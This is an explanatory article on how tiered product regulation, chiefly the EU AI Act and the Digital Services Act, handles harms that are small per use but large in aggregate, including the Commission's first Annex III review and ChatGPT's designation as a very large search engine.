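# Misclassification in tiered regulation when harm comes from aggregate use

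## What a risk tier is and how small harms add up

A risk tier is a legal class of products that carries a fixed set of duties. Legislators base these duties on the harm they expect from products in that class, so the maker of a pacemaker must prove much more before selling its product than the maker of a tongue depressor. Laws on medical devices and chemicals have worked this way for decades, and the European Union has had such a law for artificial intelligence since 2024.

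Regulators usually assign a product to a tier based on the harm it can do to one person in one use. But a product with a tiny risk per use can reach so many people, or act together with so many other products, that its aggregate harm (the total from all uses) exceeds that of products in higher tiers. The product is then in the wrong tier, even though it hasn't changed.

### Why laws use tiers

One argument for tiers is that they keep the burden of regulation in proportion to the risk. A clinical trial for every brand of sticking plaster would cost far more than the rashes it prevented. Another is that inspectors are scarce. Baldwin and Black (2016), two law professors at the London School of Economics, describe the core of risk-based regulation as the principle that regulators should concentrate on the most serious risks to their objectives. British governments have built their "better regulation"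 policy around that principle since the Hampton review of inspection and enforcement in 2005, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has made it part of its own programme.

Firms want certainty. A company that can look up its tier on a list knows its legal costs before it hires an engineer. But this means the company and the regulator settle the tier before the product has any users, when neither can know whether it will have ten thousand or a billion.

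The EU AI Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. High-risk AI systems are the most heavily regulated tier that the law permits. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical documents and make human oversight possible. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its use, for instance in hiring or credit scoring. Makers of chatbots and image generators have few duties to the public beyond disclosure, and makers of spam filters have no duties. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are regulated separately, with duties that depend on their capability, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. Much of the law has yet to take effect. After an amendment in 2026, the duties for listed high-risk uses begin in December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products begin in August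 2028.

American medical device law has sorted devices into three classes since 1976. Makers of Class I devices, such as bandages, follow general rules on labelling and manufacture. Makers of Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, usually have to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Makers of Class III devices, such as pacemakers, need approval from the Food and Drug Administration based on clinical evidence.

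The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, comes closer to regulating by quantity. Firms must register the substances they make or import and submit more test data as their yearly tonnage rises. They may also need permission for each use of a substance of very high concern.

Legislators and regulators can under-classify a product, placing it in a tier too low for the harm it does, or over-classify it, placing it in one too high. Under-classification harms people whom a known precaution would have protected. Over-classification does less visible harm. Useful products arrive late or never, small firms give up, and inspectors spend their days on files that did not need their attention. Reclassification means moving a product or a use to a higher or lower tier.

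### The arithmetic of total harm

A simple formula covers most of the cases that follow:

total expected harm = number of uses × chance of harm per use × size of each harm

Products A and B are invented examples. Product A is a specialist tool with few users and a serious risk. Product B is a mass-market service that almost never hurts anyone, and any harm it does cause is minor.

| | Product A | Product B |
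|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10,000 | 1 billion |
| Chance of harm per use | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Size of each harm | €50,000 | €2,000 |
| Expected number of harms | 10 | 1,000 |
| Expected harm per use | €50 | €0.002 |
| Total expected harm | €500,000 | €2 million |

A does 25,000 times as much harm per use as B, but B does four times as much harm in total. B's total harm passed A's when B reached 250 million uses, and no test of a single use would have detected this.

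B does not necessarily belong in A's tier. Each user of A faces a real danger and has the same claim to protection however small the group is. The kind of duty matters too. Suppose a round of testing and documentation costs €600,000 per product and halves the harm. It would prevent €250,000 of harm from A, which is less than it costs, and €1 million of harm from B, which is more. If a person must check every use at €5 a time, the checks cost €50,000 for A, a tenth of the harm at stake, but €5 billion for B. Duties that a firm pays for once therefore suit widely used products, while duties that it pays for at every use suit products that are dangerous in each use. A tier that imposes both, as the AI Act's high-risk tier does with documentation and human oversight, may fit a product like B badly even if B's total harm is large.

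Regulators rarely know all the terms of the formula. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of AI incidents combines at least three things: how readily people report, how much they use the systems, and how often a use does harm. They therefore estimate exposure and harm separately, then compare the trends.

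Mengesha and colleagues work through the case of Americans who turn to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm or fails to discourage it. They estimate that between 2024 and 2025, harm per conversation fell to about 55% of its earlier level while exposure roughly tripled, so total harm rose by about two thirds. Their proposed scheme classifies this combination as "Mitigating" because each conversation has become safer. An official who judged the product use by use would also see an improvement. The numbers are rough. One incident database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, and the twelve represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms because some of them describe whole groups of users.

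### Three ways in which scale matters

Sometimes scale only reveals a fault that was in the product from the first sale but caused harm too rarely for anyone to have seen it. A developer who tests Product B 10,000 times before launch has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing even one harm, and would need about three million trials for a 95 per cent chance. Medical researchers have long known about this problem. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, though the rate of fatal complications was only about one in 1,000 a year.

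Language models have faults of this sort. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model can behave well throughout a small trial and still give out dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. The paper's method estimates the probability that each test query triggers the unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grow regularly as the number of queries rises, so a developer can extrapolate beyond the test. The forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as the test contained. This is useful, but a developer with 10,000 test queries could forecast only up to ten million queries, a hundredth of Product B's billion uses.

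In other cases nothing is hidden and the harm adds up. A scam that takes €20 from each of a million people costs them €20 million, and the last victim loses as much as the first. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described this pattern for disease in 1981 and at more length in 1985. His clearest example is Down's syndrome, which becomes more likely as mothers get older. The chance was 0.7 per 1,000 births for women under 30, 13.1 for women aged 40 to 44 and 34.6 for women of 45 and over. But women under 30 had 78 per cent of all babies, and so had 51 per cent of the babies with Down's syndrome, compared with 13 per cent for women of 40 and over. A programme limited to women of 40 and over would have missed about seven cases in eight.

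Rose concluded from such figures that a measure that greatly benefits a population offers little to each person who takes part, which he called the prevention paradox. For example, most people who wear a seat belt never need it. A regulator who wants to put duties on a low-tier product faces the same paradox, because nearly every user can truthfully say that the product never hurt them.

Rose also argued that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing sick and healthy people would make lung cancer look like a genetic disease, because there would be no non-smokers to study. Similarly, once everyone uses a product, its total harm is at its greatest, but investigators have no unexposed group to compare with users.

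Numbers like those Rose worked with already exist for chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer AI service, for exchanges that could weaken users' control over their own beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of each type occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. By the paper's estimate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with a severe potential to distort the user's understanding of reality. The 100 million is an assumption, and a potential for distortion is not yet an injury. Still, an official who judged conversations one at a time would see little cause for concern in a rate of about one in 1,300.

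Combination harm arises only when several products or many uses act together. Chlorofluorocarbons became popular in refrigerators and spray cans because they were neither flammable nor toxic, but millions of tonnes released over decades thinned the ozone layer. Elections have a sharper threshold. Suppose a candidate trails by 10,000 votes, and a chatbot brings out one extra supporter for every 1,000 conversations it holds. The chatbot changes the result only if it holds more than ten million conversations.

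The formula doesn't work here because the chance that one use does harm depends on how many other uses there are. An official could divide the damage by eleven million to get an average per conversation, but that average would not be the harm done by any actual conversation. No one could have found the harm by testing the chatbot on its own either, however long the test.

In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn called this pattern "the tyranny of small decisions", which is still its best-known name. His example was the passenger train to Ithaca, New York. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells the story with passages from his essay. The train was slow and uncomfortable but ran in all weathers. People went by car, bus or plane when they could, and no single trip determined whether the line survived. The railway closed it in May 1959, to the dismay of the people who had stayed away. Kahn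 wrote that consumers can fall victim to "the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose. He believed that residents would have pledged more each year to keep the train than they spent on tickets, but his evidence was thin because he relied on his own answer to that question.

Kahn was writing about markets, and Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, extended the argument to land and water, where officials as well as buyers make the small decisions. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshes. Owners and planners converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time. Nobody planned the total loss, and no public body ever considered whether to accept it. Product-by-product classification can go wrong in the same way, when each decision is defensible but nobody decides whether the total harm is acceptable.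 Odum wanted stronger decision-makers at the top, but noted that such agencies get bogged down in their own procedures and leave the choice to lower levels by default.

### The low-risk majority

Regulators have the same problem in their caseloads. Jotwell, a site where law professors review recent scholarship, describes work by the legal scholar Adelman on air pollution in the United States. Large industrial sources, the obvious targets for inspection, contribute only a small fraction of the pollution, especially in the big cities where the air is worst. Much of the rest comes from vehicles, power plants, and many small sources that are extremely hard to manage.

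Black and Baldwin examined this problem from the regulator's side in two 2012 papers. Low-risk sites make up most of what most agencies oversee, and an agency that strictly follows the risk-based rule will hardly ever visit them. According to LSE's *making waste treatment safer business*, the four environment agencies of the United Kingdom and Ireland had traditionally focused on high-risk sites, but came to see that they had to widen their focus while their budgets shrank. *When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin 2012) takes "low risk" to mean "low priority". On that reading, the label reflects an agency's choice about where to direct its attention, and the agency has to be ready to justify that choice.

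Septic tanks in Ireland show how small harms can add up. A single tank is a very minor hazard, but rural Ireland depends on hundreds of thousands of them, and in 2009 the European Court of Justice found the country in breach of EU law over their inspection. Ireland was then fined €2 million. The Irish environment agency drew up a national inspection plan using a method designed by Black and Baldwin, which sorts activities by the nature of the risk and the nature of the people or firms responsible for it, then matches a regulatory tool to each. Owners had to register their tanks and disclose the risks themselves, so inspectors no longer had to discover those risks and could choose their visits by risk. This duty was light enough to impose on every owner, and the agency introduced it without moving septic tanks into the same tier as chemical plants.

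The European Commission approved the plan. LSE's *Risk based regulation*, which describes this episode, is the university's own account of the impact of its research. It documents that agencies adopted and praised the method, but gives no figures on whether the water got cleaner. *Risk Regulation and Transnationality* (2014), an article on the same episode, emphasizes outside pressure on the agency, which rethought how it handled lower risks after EU institutions intervened.

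Septic tanks stay in one place, and an agency can count them. Other products spread faster and across borders, and there are four broad views on how to regulate them. The first is that lawmakers should keep classifying products by intended purpose, which is the use a provider states in instructions, sales material and technical documents, and should revise the list of high-risk purposes as evidence comes in. The second is to make scale part of the test, so that the number of users, the computing power behind a model or the size of the company decides the tier. The third, inspired by chemicals law, is cumulative assessment, in which regulators judge the combined effect of all the sources of a harm instead of each source alone. The fourth is to leave the tier unchanged and act on the harm directly, for instance by making banks repay fraud victims whatever product the fraudster used.

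## Classifying by intended purpose and revising the list

The EU AI Act follows the first of the four views, under which a system's tier depends on the purpose stated by its provider, the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market. The European Commission, which drafted the law and helps enforce it, holds this view. Most member states that took part in the first review of the list of high-risk purposes saw no reason to change the list.

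### The case for purpose

A firm knows the purpose of its product before the first sale, so a company that builds software to rank job applicants can design its tests and records to meet the high-risk duties from the start. It cannot know whether fifty or fifty thousand employers will buy the software. If the tier depended on sales, the company would learn its duties only after the product had spread, when changing the design is most expensive.

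Classifying by purpose also protects people whom a count of users would overlook. An applicant rejected by faulty software loses the job no matter how many other employers use it, just as each user of Product A faced a real danger although there were only 10,000 uses. A provider also cannot easily retract a stated purpose, because it has to describe that purpose in documents that an inspector can read. A customer who puts an unlisted system to a listed use takes on the provider's duties under Article 25.

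Supporters of this view do not need the list to be complete, because the Commission can add uses by delegated act, which lets it amend parts of a law without a new full legislative procedure. When it does so, the AI Act requires it to consider how widely people are likely to use the systems and how much harm they have done or could do. A firm looking up its product on the list can ignore scale. If a harmless-looking use turns out to do great harm in total, the Commission can move the whole use into the high-risk tier, and every provider gets the same notice. On paper this deals with aggregate harm, but whether it does so in practice depends on how the Act's articles fit together and how the Commission has used them.

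### From a stated purpose to a tier

Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. Misuse is therefore outside the intended purpose, even when it is easy to foresee.

The European Commission explains how it reads this and the related articles in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The draft is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. In early December the draft still appeared to be the latest text.

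Article 6 has two routes into the high-risk tier. The first is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The system is high-risk if it is the product or a safety component of it, and if an outside body must check the product. The second route is through Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The legislators named particular uses within each area, and a system for any other use in the area stays out of the tier.

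For this second route, the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant". The provider must classify the system before putting it on the market, and the number of people who later use it does not affect the classification.

Two paragraphs of the draft make the test stricter than it sounds. Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples or advertising promote the same uses. A popular chatbot could therefore be a high-risk system because its maker failed to rule out high-risk uses. This classification is separate from the tier for the underlying models.

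Under paragraph 75, officials treat several linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. This includes AI agents that work in sequence, so a provider cannot get a hiring tool classified as harmless by splitting it into five modules. The rule partly addresses combination harm, but only where someone has configured the parts to serve a listed purpose together. Unconnected products from different firms remain separate systems even if they affect the same voters or victims.

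A system with a listed purpose can still leave the tier through Article 6(3), which the European Commission calls the filter. It has to meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
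- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for passes the filter, but software that scores the applicants does not. A system can never pass if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or behaviour.

The provider decides for itself whether its system meets a condition. The provider must record its reasons before selling the system, show them to an authority on request and enter the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, kept these duties but cut two items from the database entry.

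The Commission states in the draft that there is no independent assessment of risk besides the four conditions, all of which concern the system's part in reaching a decision. Suppose sorting software of the permitted kind misfiles one school application in 10,000. In one town, hardly anyone would notice. If the software handled 50 million applications a year, it would misfile 5,000 of them and still be performing a narrow procedural task. To bring it back into the tier because of its reach, the Commission would have to rewrite the conditions, which it may also do by delegated act.

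Products already on sale get a further exemption. The duties for listed uses begin on 2 December 2027, and under the amended Article 111 they apply to a system that reached the market before then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Gaining users is not a design change, so it seems a product could grow a hundredfold after December 2027 and stay exempt. AI products rarely go unchanged for long, which should limit the gap.

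### How the list can grow

Under Article 7 the Commission can add a use to Annex III if the use belongs to one of the eight existing areas and its risk of harm is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. In judging the risk, the Commission weighs criteria such as the extent of use, the extent of harm, the intended purpose and the kind of data. To remove a use, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. Each change requires a delegated act, which takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council (representing the member states' governments) objects within three months.

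The European Commission's *Article 112* page reproduces the provision that sets the timetable. The Commission must assess once a year whether to amend Annex III and the list of banned practices in Article 5. It must review the eight areas by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. Adding an area or a ban requires a legislative proposal and the agreement of Parliament and Council. The EU treaties let legislators delegate only the non-essential parts of a law, and the choice of which parts of life to regulate is presumably essential.

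The difference between uses and areas matters for political disinformation and for fraud. The following is an inference from the articles, not a Commission position. Disinformation fits inside area 8, justice and democratic processes, so the Commission could add, for example, systems that generate realistic video of candidates without a new law if it showed that they are as risky as the systems already listed.

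No area on the list clearly covers fraud by AI. Area 5 covers access to services such as credit and insurance, and area 6 covers the tools that police and other authorities use. A lawyer might argue that a scam that empties a bank account interferes with the victim's enjoyment of an essential service, but the uses now listed under area 5 mostly concern who gets a benefit, a loan or an insurance policy. Fraud would more probably need a new area. The original AI Act took three years from proposal to publication, and the 2026 amendment took eight months. The Commission is free to propose a new area before its August 2028 review, but if it waited until then, the area might exist in 2029 at the faster pace or in 2031 at the slower one.

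Adding an entry to the list might not achieve much, because the entry would still classify systems by their intended purpose. Fraudsters clone voices and write messages with tools that providers sell for dubbing films and answering email. An entry for "AI systems intended for fraud" would cover only tools sold openly to criminals, and the sellers of those tools are unlikely to file technical documentation.

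### AI intended to influence elections

Annex III already has one entry on elections, point 8(b), which covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote, including whether they vote at all. The entry applies only if people are directly exposed to the system's output, so it excludes software that schedules rallies or predicts which donors will give again.

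The European Commission's draft gives these examples of high-risk systems under this entry: software that targets political advertisements at voters, a chatbot that argues for a candidate on a campaign's behalf, and an AI application that recommends a party after asking about a voter's opinions. The entry does not cover a text generator that drafts slogans for party staff to review and deliver, or neutral chatbots that tell people where and when to vote. The filter may exempt an AI tool that checks the tone of campaign texts people have already written.

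A system falls under point 8(b) only if it is intended to influence the vote, and the European Commission does not count systems that might do so only as a by-product. It therefore excludes the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media, although it accepts that they can influence political opinions. The Commission also disregards a system's actual effect, so a recommender system with 200 million users could decide an election without being high-risk, while a campaign chatbot with 200 users is high-risk even if it never changes a vote.

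General chatbots fall in between. In the draft, the Commission exempts chatbots with sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice or providing only neutral facts about an election. Together with paragraph 12, this suggests that a chatbot that readily tells people whom to vote for would be high-risk, though the Commission does not say so directly. That would be an achievement for the purpose view, because the makers of the most popular chatbots would have good reason to build in a refusal, and no official would have to count their users. But the refusal covers only voting advice. A chatbot can also shift opinion through millions of answers about taxes or immigration without anyone intending it, and a very small effect per conversation can decide an election.

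The Commission considers deliberate manipulation a matter for other laws. It describes the AI Act as product safety law for systems that people use legitimately, and leaves foreign interference to the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and to the EU's rules on political advertising. This division is coherent, and it means that adding disinformation to Annex III would contradict the Commission's view of what the high-risk tier is for.

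### The first annual review

The European Commission adopted its first assessment under Article 112 on 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) proposed no change to Annex III or the list of bans, but noted one possible gap in the bans.

Officials applied a separate test to each list. A new ban had to target a harmful practice that Article 5 did not cover and other EU laws did not deal with. A new high-risk use had to meet the two conditions of Article 7, and the Commission stressed that novelty or public concern would not be enough. It then gathered evidence from member states, a public consultation and incident databases.

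Most member states at the relevant meetings saw no need to change the bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many took the same position on Annex III, seven of them in writing. They mainly argued that it was too early, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and national authorities had no experience with them. Individual governments suggested additions, including a ban on AI that produces malware, and high-risk status for therapy chatbots and for AI that helps decide on driving or firearms licences. The Commission listed all three for further monitoring.

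The consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses. Organisations submitted 409 of these, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society groups. Around 20 per cent of respondents wanted additions to Annex III, and slightly more than 10 per cent wanted new bans. The Commission reports that a substantial number found the high-risk list adequate, but that number includes everyone who left the question blank, so it is unclear how many actually held that view.

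The incidents, which are the most interesting part for aggregate harm, came mainly from an OECD monitor that uses AI to collect media reports. It contained 3,791 incidents from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025. The Commission sorted them by the part of the law that might apply, but gave only approximate shares because many summaries were too short to classify with confidence.

| Group | Share of incidents | Rough number |
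|---|---|---|
| Outside the AI Act or covered by other EU laws, such as privacy and copyright disputes | Almost half | Under 1,900 |
| AI in regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles | About 10% | 380 |
| Unlabelled deepfakes, and risks that had not yet caused harm | The rest, roughly 10% | 400 |
| Possible banned practices | About 20% | 760 |
| Within an Annex III area | About 10% | 380 |

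The Commission looked more closely at only the last two groups, about 30 per cent of the total. It set aside the incidents involving regulated products and unlabelled deepfakes because it expected rules not yet in force to reduce them. That expectation may prove right, but no one had evidence for it at the time.

This method could hardly have detected aggregate harm. Each entry is an event that reached the news, and one entry can stand for a single accident or for a fraud with thousands of victims. Officials asked which article covered each incident, but did not add up the losses across incidents or compare them with the number of users. They also compared each candidate for the high-risk list individually with uses already on it. For instance, they decided that AI cameras that detect traffic offences did not qualify because the consequences for a driver are milder than those of a criminal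 case. The criteria in Article 7 would have allowed officials to consider how many drivers the cameras monitor, but the reason they gave was the severity for each person.

Political disinformation accounted for "a significant number of incidents", mostly deepfake videos and images. The Commission agreed that these belong to area 8 by subject and that no listed use clearly covers them, but it proposed no addition to the list. It argued that labelling duties under Article 50 of the AI Act already address part of the risk, and that the existing bans on manipulative AI, the Digital Services Act and the rules on political advertising may address more of it. It said its forthcoming guidelines would clarify whether some of these systems fall under point 8(b).

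The draft guidelines had come out the day before. They give little support to a wide reading, since they exclude tools that only generate campaign content and refer manipulation to other laws. The Commission could still change this in the final version. If it does not, most of the problem that the review left to the guidelines will have to be dealt with elsewhere.

The Commission gave scams even less attention, considering them only as a possible banned practice and not discussing a place for them in Annex III. It concluded that the existing bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people might apply where an AI system causes significant financial harm, for example through a deepfake of a family member, and where there is a plausible causal link between the system and the loss. It will watch how member states interpret "significant". This is the central question for small frauds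 on a large scale, because the €20 scam with a million victims causes a significant loss in total but not to any one victim. The Commission did not say whether the total or the individual loss counts.

Its general reason for waiting was lack of experience. The bans had applied since February 2025, but authorities could enforce them only from August 2026. For high-risk systems, neither the duties nor the final guidelines were in place. This is a fair reason for not judging how well the rules work, but a weaker one for not measuring harm, since people lose money to scams whether or not a regulation has taken effect.

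The wait will also be longer than the review implied, because officials hope to learn about gaps in Annex III from the authorities that enforce it, and enforcement for listed uses now starts in December 2027. Enforcement was delayed partly because the technical standards that firms need to show compliance are late. According to the European Parliament's research service, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. This also weakens the claim that firms can plan ahead, since they can look up their tier but most of the standards for meeting its duties do not yet exist.

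The next assessment is due in 2026. It will focus especially on the subjects flagged in the first one, which include disinformation, scams, AI companions, addictive design, debt collection and insurance.

### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The Commission acknowledged only one gap, which concerned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. Officials found that the existing bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover such systems, because the software does not manipulate its victims into doing anything. The Commission promised to analyze this "potential regulatory gap" further.

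Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council had already agreed on a ban to close the gap on 7 May 2026, thirteen days before the Commission adopted its review. The ban was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill meant mainly to simplify and postpone parts of the AI Act. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 had not included it, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council added the ban in its negotiating position in March 2026, and Parliament proposed an equivalent ban at the same time. The two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, it entered into force on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

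In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council cite the "deployment and widespread use" of such systems since 2024, the spread of "nudification" apps, and technology that enables "abuse at scale". The scale of use evidently influenced them, but the preamble also describes each image as sexual violence with possibly lasting psychological effects. The legislators moved a use that was already grave for each victim and had become common, so their decision is a poor precedent for a product whose harm is tiny for any one person and serious only in total.

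The wording of the ban is a more useful precedent because it goes beyond intended purpose. A provider breaks the law by selling a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also breaks the law if its system can foreseeably and reproducibly produce the material without significant technical modification and it has not installed reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must take foreseeable misuse into account, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The preamble lists training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse as possible measures. Organisations and people who use a system, which the Act calls deployers, break the law only if they use it for the purpose of making the material.

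Under Article 3(12), a general image generator's purpose does not include foreseeable misuse, so a ban based on purpose alone would have covered the specialised apps but missed the much larger general tools. The legislators evidently saw this and added foreseeability. The duty to correct misuse also continues after the sale, whereas classification under Annex III happens before it. A similar test for voice cloning or political deepfakes is conceivable, but filtering would be harder because software can often recognise a nude image but cannot determine from a cloned voice whether the caller is a relative or a thief.

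Supporters of the purpose view can fairly count the episode as a success. The law changed after evidence of a new harm appeared, and the ban applied about nine months after the Council's position. However, the mechanism they rely on, the Commission's power to add high-risk uses by delegated act, played no part, and the first annual review produced no new use to add. Article 5 can change only through full legislation, and a suitable bill happened to be before Parliament for other reasons. The regulation that introduced the ban also postponed the duties for existing high-risk uses by 16 months.

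### Risk hacking

One objection to the whole approach is that providers can shape their own risk estimates. They write the purpose that determines the tier, decide whether to claim the filter, and check their own reasoning. A provider can therefore adjust a system's description until the risk comes out low, which critics call risk hacking. This need not involve lying. A firm might say that software that scores job applicants "organises" applications, present a recommendation as background information, or leave out of its documents the use that most of its customers have in mind. Providers have a strong incentive to do this, because a system outside the high-risk tier avoids all the main high-risk duties.

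The European Commission anticipates most of these moves in the draft guidelines. Officials will read the filter narrowly. Software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" makes a value judgement, so its task is not merely procedural, and software that recommends a specific outcome for a case is not merely preparatory. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the tier. Under Article 80, national authorities can re-examine a provider's classification, order the provider to comply, and fine it if it misclassified a system to avoid the rules. They can see in the database who has claimed the filter, and the Commission encourages customers to check the database before they buy.

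This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't account for providers that describe their systems so that no listed purpose applies. A provider has to register a system only if it acknowledges that the system has a listed purpose, whether it then accepts the high-risk tier or claims the filter. Inspectors would have to find unregistered systems by other means, such as complaints or the providers' own advertising. The reply is also untested, since in May 2026 member states were still designating their authorities and the high-risk duties for listed uses were a year away.

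Better inspection would help against providers that misdescribe their products, but not when a provider truthfully describes a video generator or a writing assistant, excludes the listed uses in all its material, and sells the product to hundreds of millions of people. An inspector would find that product correctly classified, however much total harm it did.

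## Classifying by number of users, computing power or company

A purpose test puts a video generator with hundreds of millions of users in the same tier as one with fifty. Supporters of the second view argue that if scale turns a negligible risk into a large harm, the law should classify products by scale, or by the capability that makes a product useful almost everywhere, and give less weight to the provider's stated purpose.

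The best argument for user thresholds is that officials can know in time whether a product meets them. The maker of Product B could have read its number of uses from a server log long before anyone could measure its chance of harm. A user threshold also applies without proof that the product caused harm. An official who wanted stricter duties for a chatbot because of its effect on elections would otherwise have to demonstrate that effect first, which gets harder as the unexposed group shrinks, as Rose argued about smoking. A provider cannot avoid the threshold by rewording its sales material.

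Existing laws measure scale by a service's users, by the computing power that went into a model, or by the size of the company.

### The 45 million line

The Digital Services Act has a special tier for very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. According to the European Commission, providers must update their user figures at least every six months, and a service has four months to comply once the Commission designates it. The designation ends if the service stays below the threshold for an uninterrupted year, according to the text of Article 33 reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a pornographic streaming site, under this rule in May 2025.

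A very large online service must assess its systemic risks every year, and again before it launches a function that could critically affect those risks. They include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors, and physical and mental well-being. The company must then reduce the risks it finds, pay independent auditors, keep a public archive of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

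These duties suit aggregate harm unusually well. The company must examine the effect of the whole service, even if no single post or answer has been found dangerous. Its assessment must also cover votes that a chatbot shifts as a by-product, which Annex III leaves out. Most of the duties create a yearly cost for the firm rather than a cost for each use.

A company that writes its own assessment can write a poor one. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The fine came almost exactly two years after Temu's designation, so the tier's rules are enforced, but slowly.

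### How long ChatGPT waited

OpenAI publishes an EU user figure only for ChatGPT's web search function. Search Engine Land reported that this figure rose from 11.2 million to 41.3 million between consecutive counts, just below the threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives the latest number.

| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Multiple of the threshold |
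|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

The figure of 120.4 million was public by 21 October 2025, when a post that Travel Tomorrow reproduced drew attention to it. The Commission said it was assessing the number. In February 2026 the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told members of the European Parliament that she aimed to conclude the procedure in the first quarter (Stieffatre, 2026, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'*). OpenAI published the next figure on 27 April, after the quarter had ended, and Brandstätter (2026) reported in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* that the Commission was still carrying out its assessment.

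The European Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, along with the discussion site Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot in the tier. OpenAI must comply with the extra duties by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), so they do not yet apply in early December 2026.

The Commission therefore took 314 days from the first public report of a crossing to designate ChatGPT, and the duties begin more than 14 months after that report. ChatGPT actually crossed the threshold earlier. The reported 41.3 million was an average over six months of very fast growth, so the monthly number had probably passed 45 million by the end of March 2025. If so, ChatGPT will have spent about 21 months above the threshold before the duties apply. Its search users grew by more than half between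 the first report and the latest count.

### Whether a chatbot is a search engine

The delay was over the type of service, not the number of users. The threshold of 45 million users applies only to online platforms and search engines, so a service that is neither can have any number of users without entering the tier. An online platform stores information that its users provide and distributes it to the public. A search engine, under Article 3(j), lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format.

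ChatGPT fits neither description neatly, because it writes its own text. Legal scholars led by Philipp Hacker argued in 2023 that large generative models therefore fall outside the legal category of hosting services, which includes online platforms, because the user requests the information but the model produces it. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, respond that the law leaves the format of results open. A chatbot with web access finds pages and reports what they contain, and a recital of the AI Act (one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) describes chatbots doing this as a form of online search. Website owners can also keep their pages out of ChatGPT's results with the same kind of tags they use for Google.

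Lorente and Gardhouse also want to count ChatGPT as a search engine when it answers from its training alone, since it serves the same need. This is harder to accept, because the model isn't retrieving anything from websites at that moment, and the law's definition of an active user refers to people who see indexed information. Their argument is stronger for custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that customers build and publish for others, because these do look like content on a platform.

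The Commission decided that ChatGPT was a "hybrid service" and classified it as a search engine, apparently for practical reasons. An unnamed Commission official told Stieffatre that ChatGPT can send people to a website if they ask, and that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok in X.

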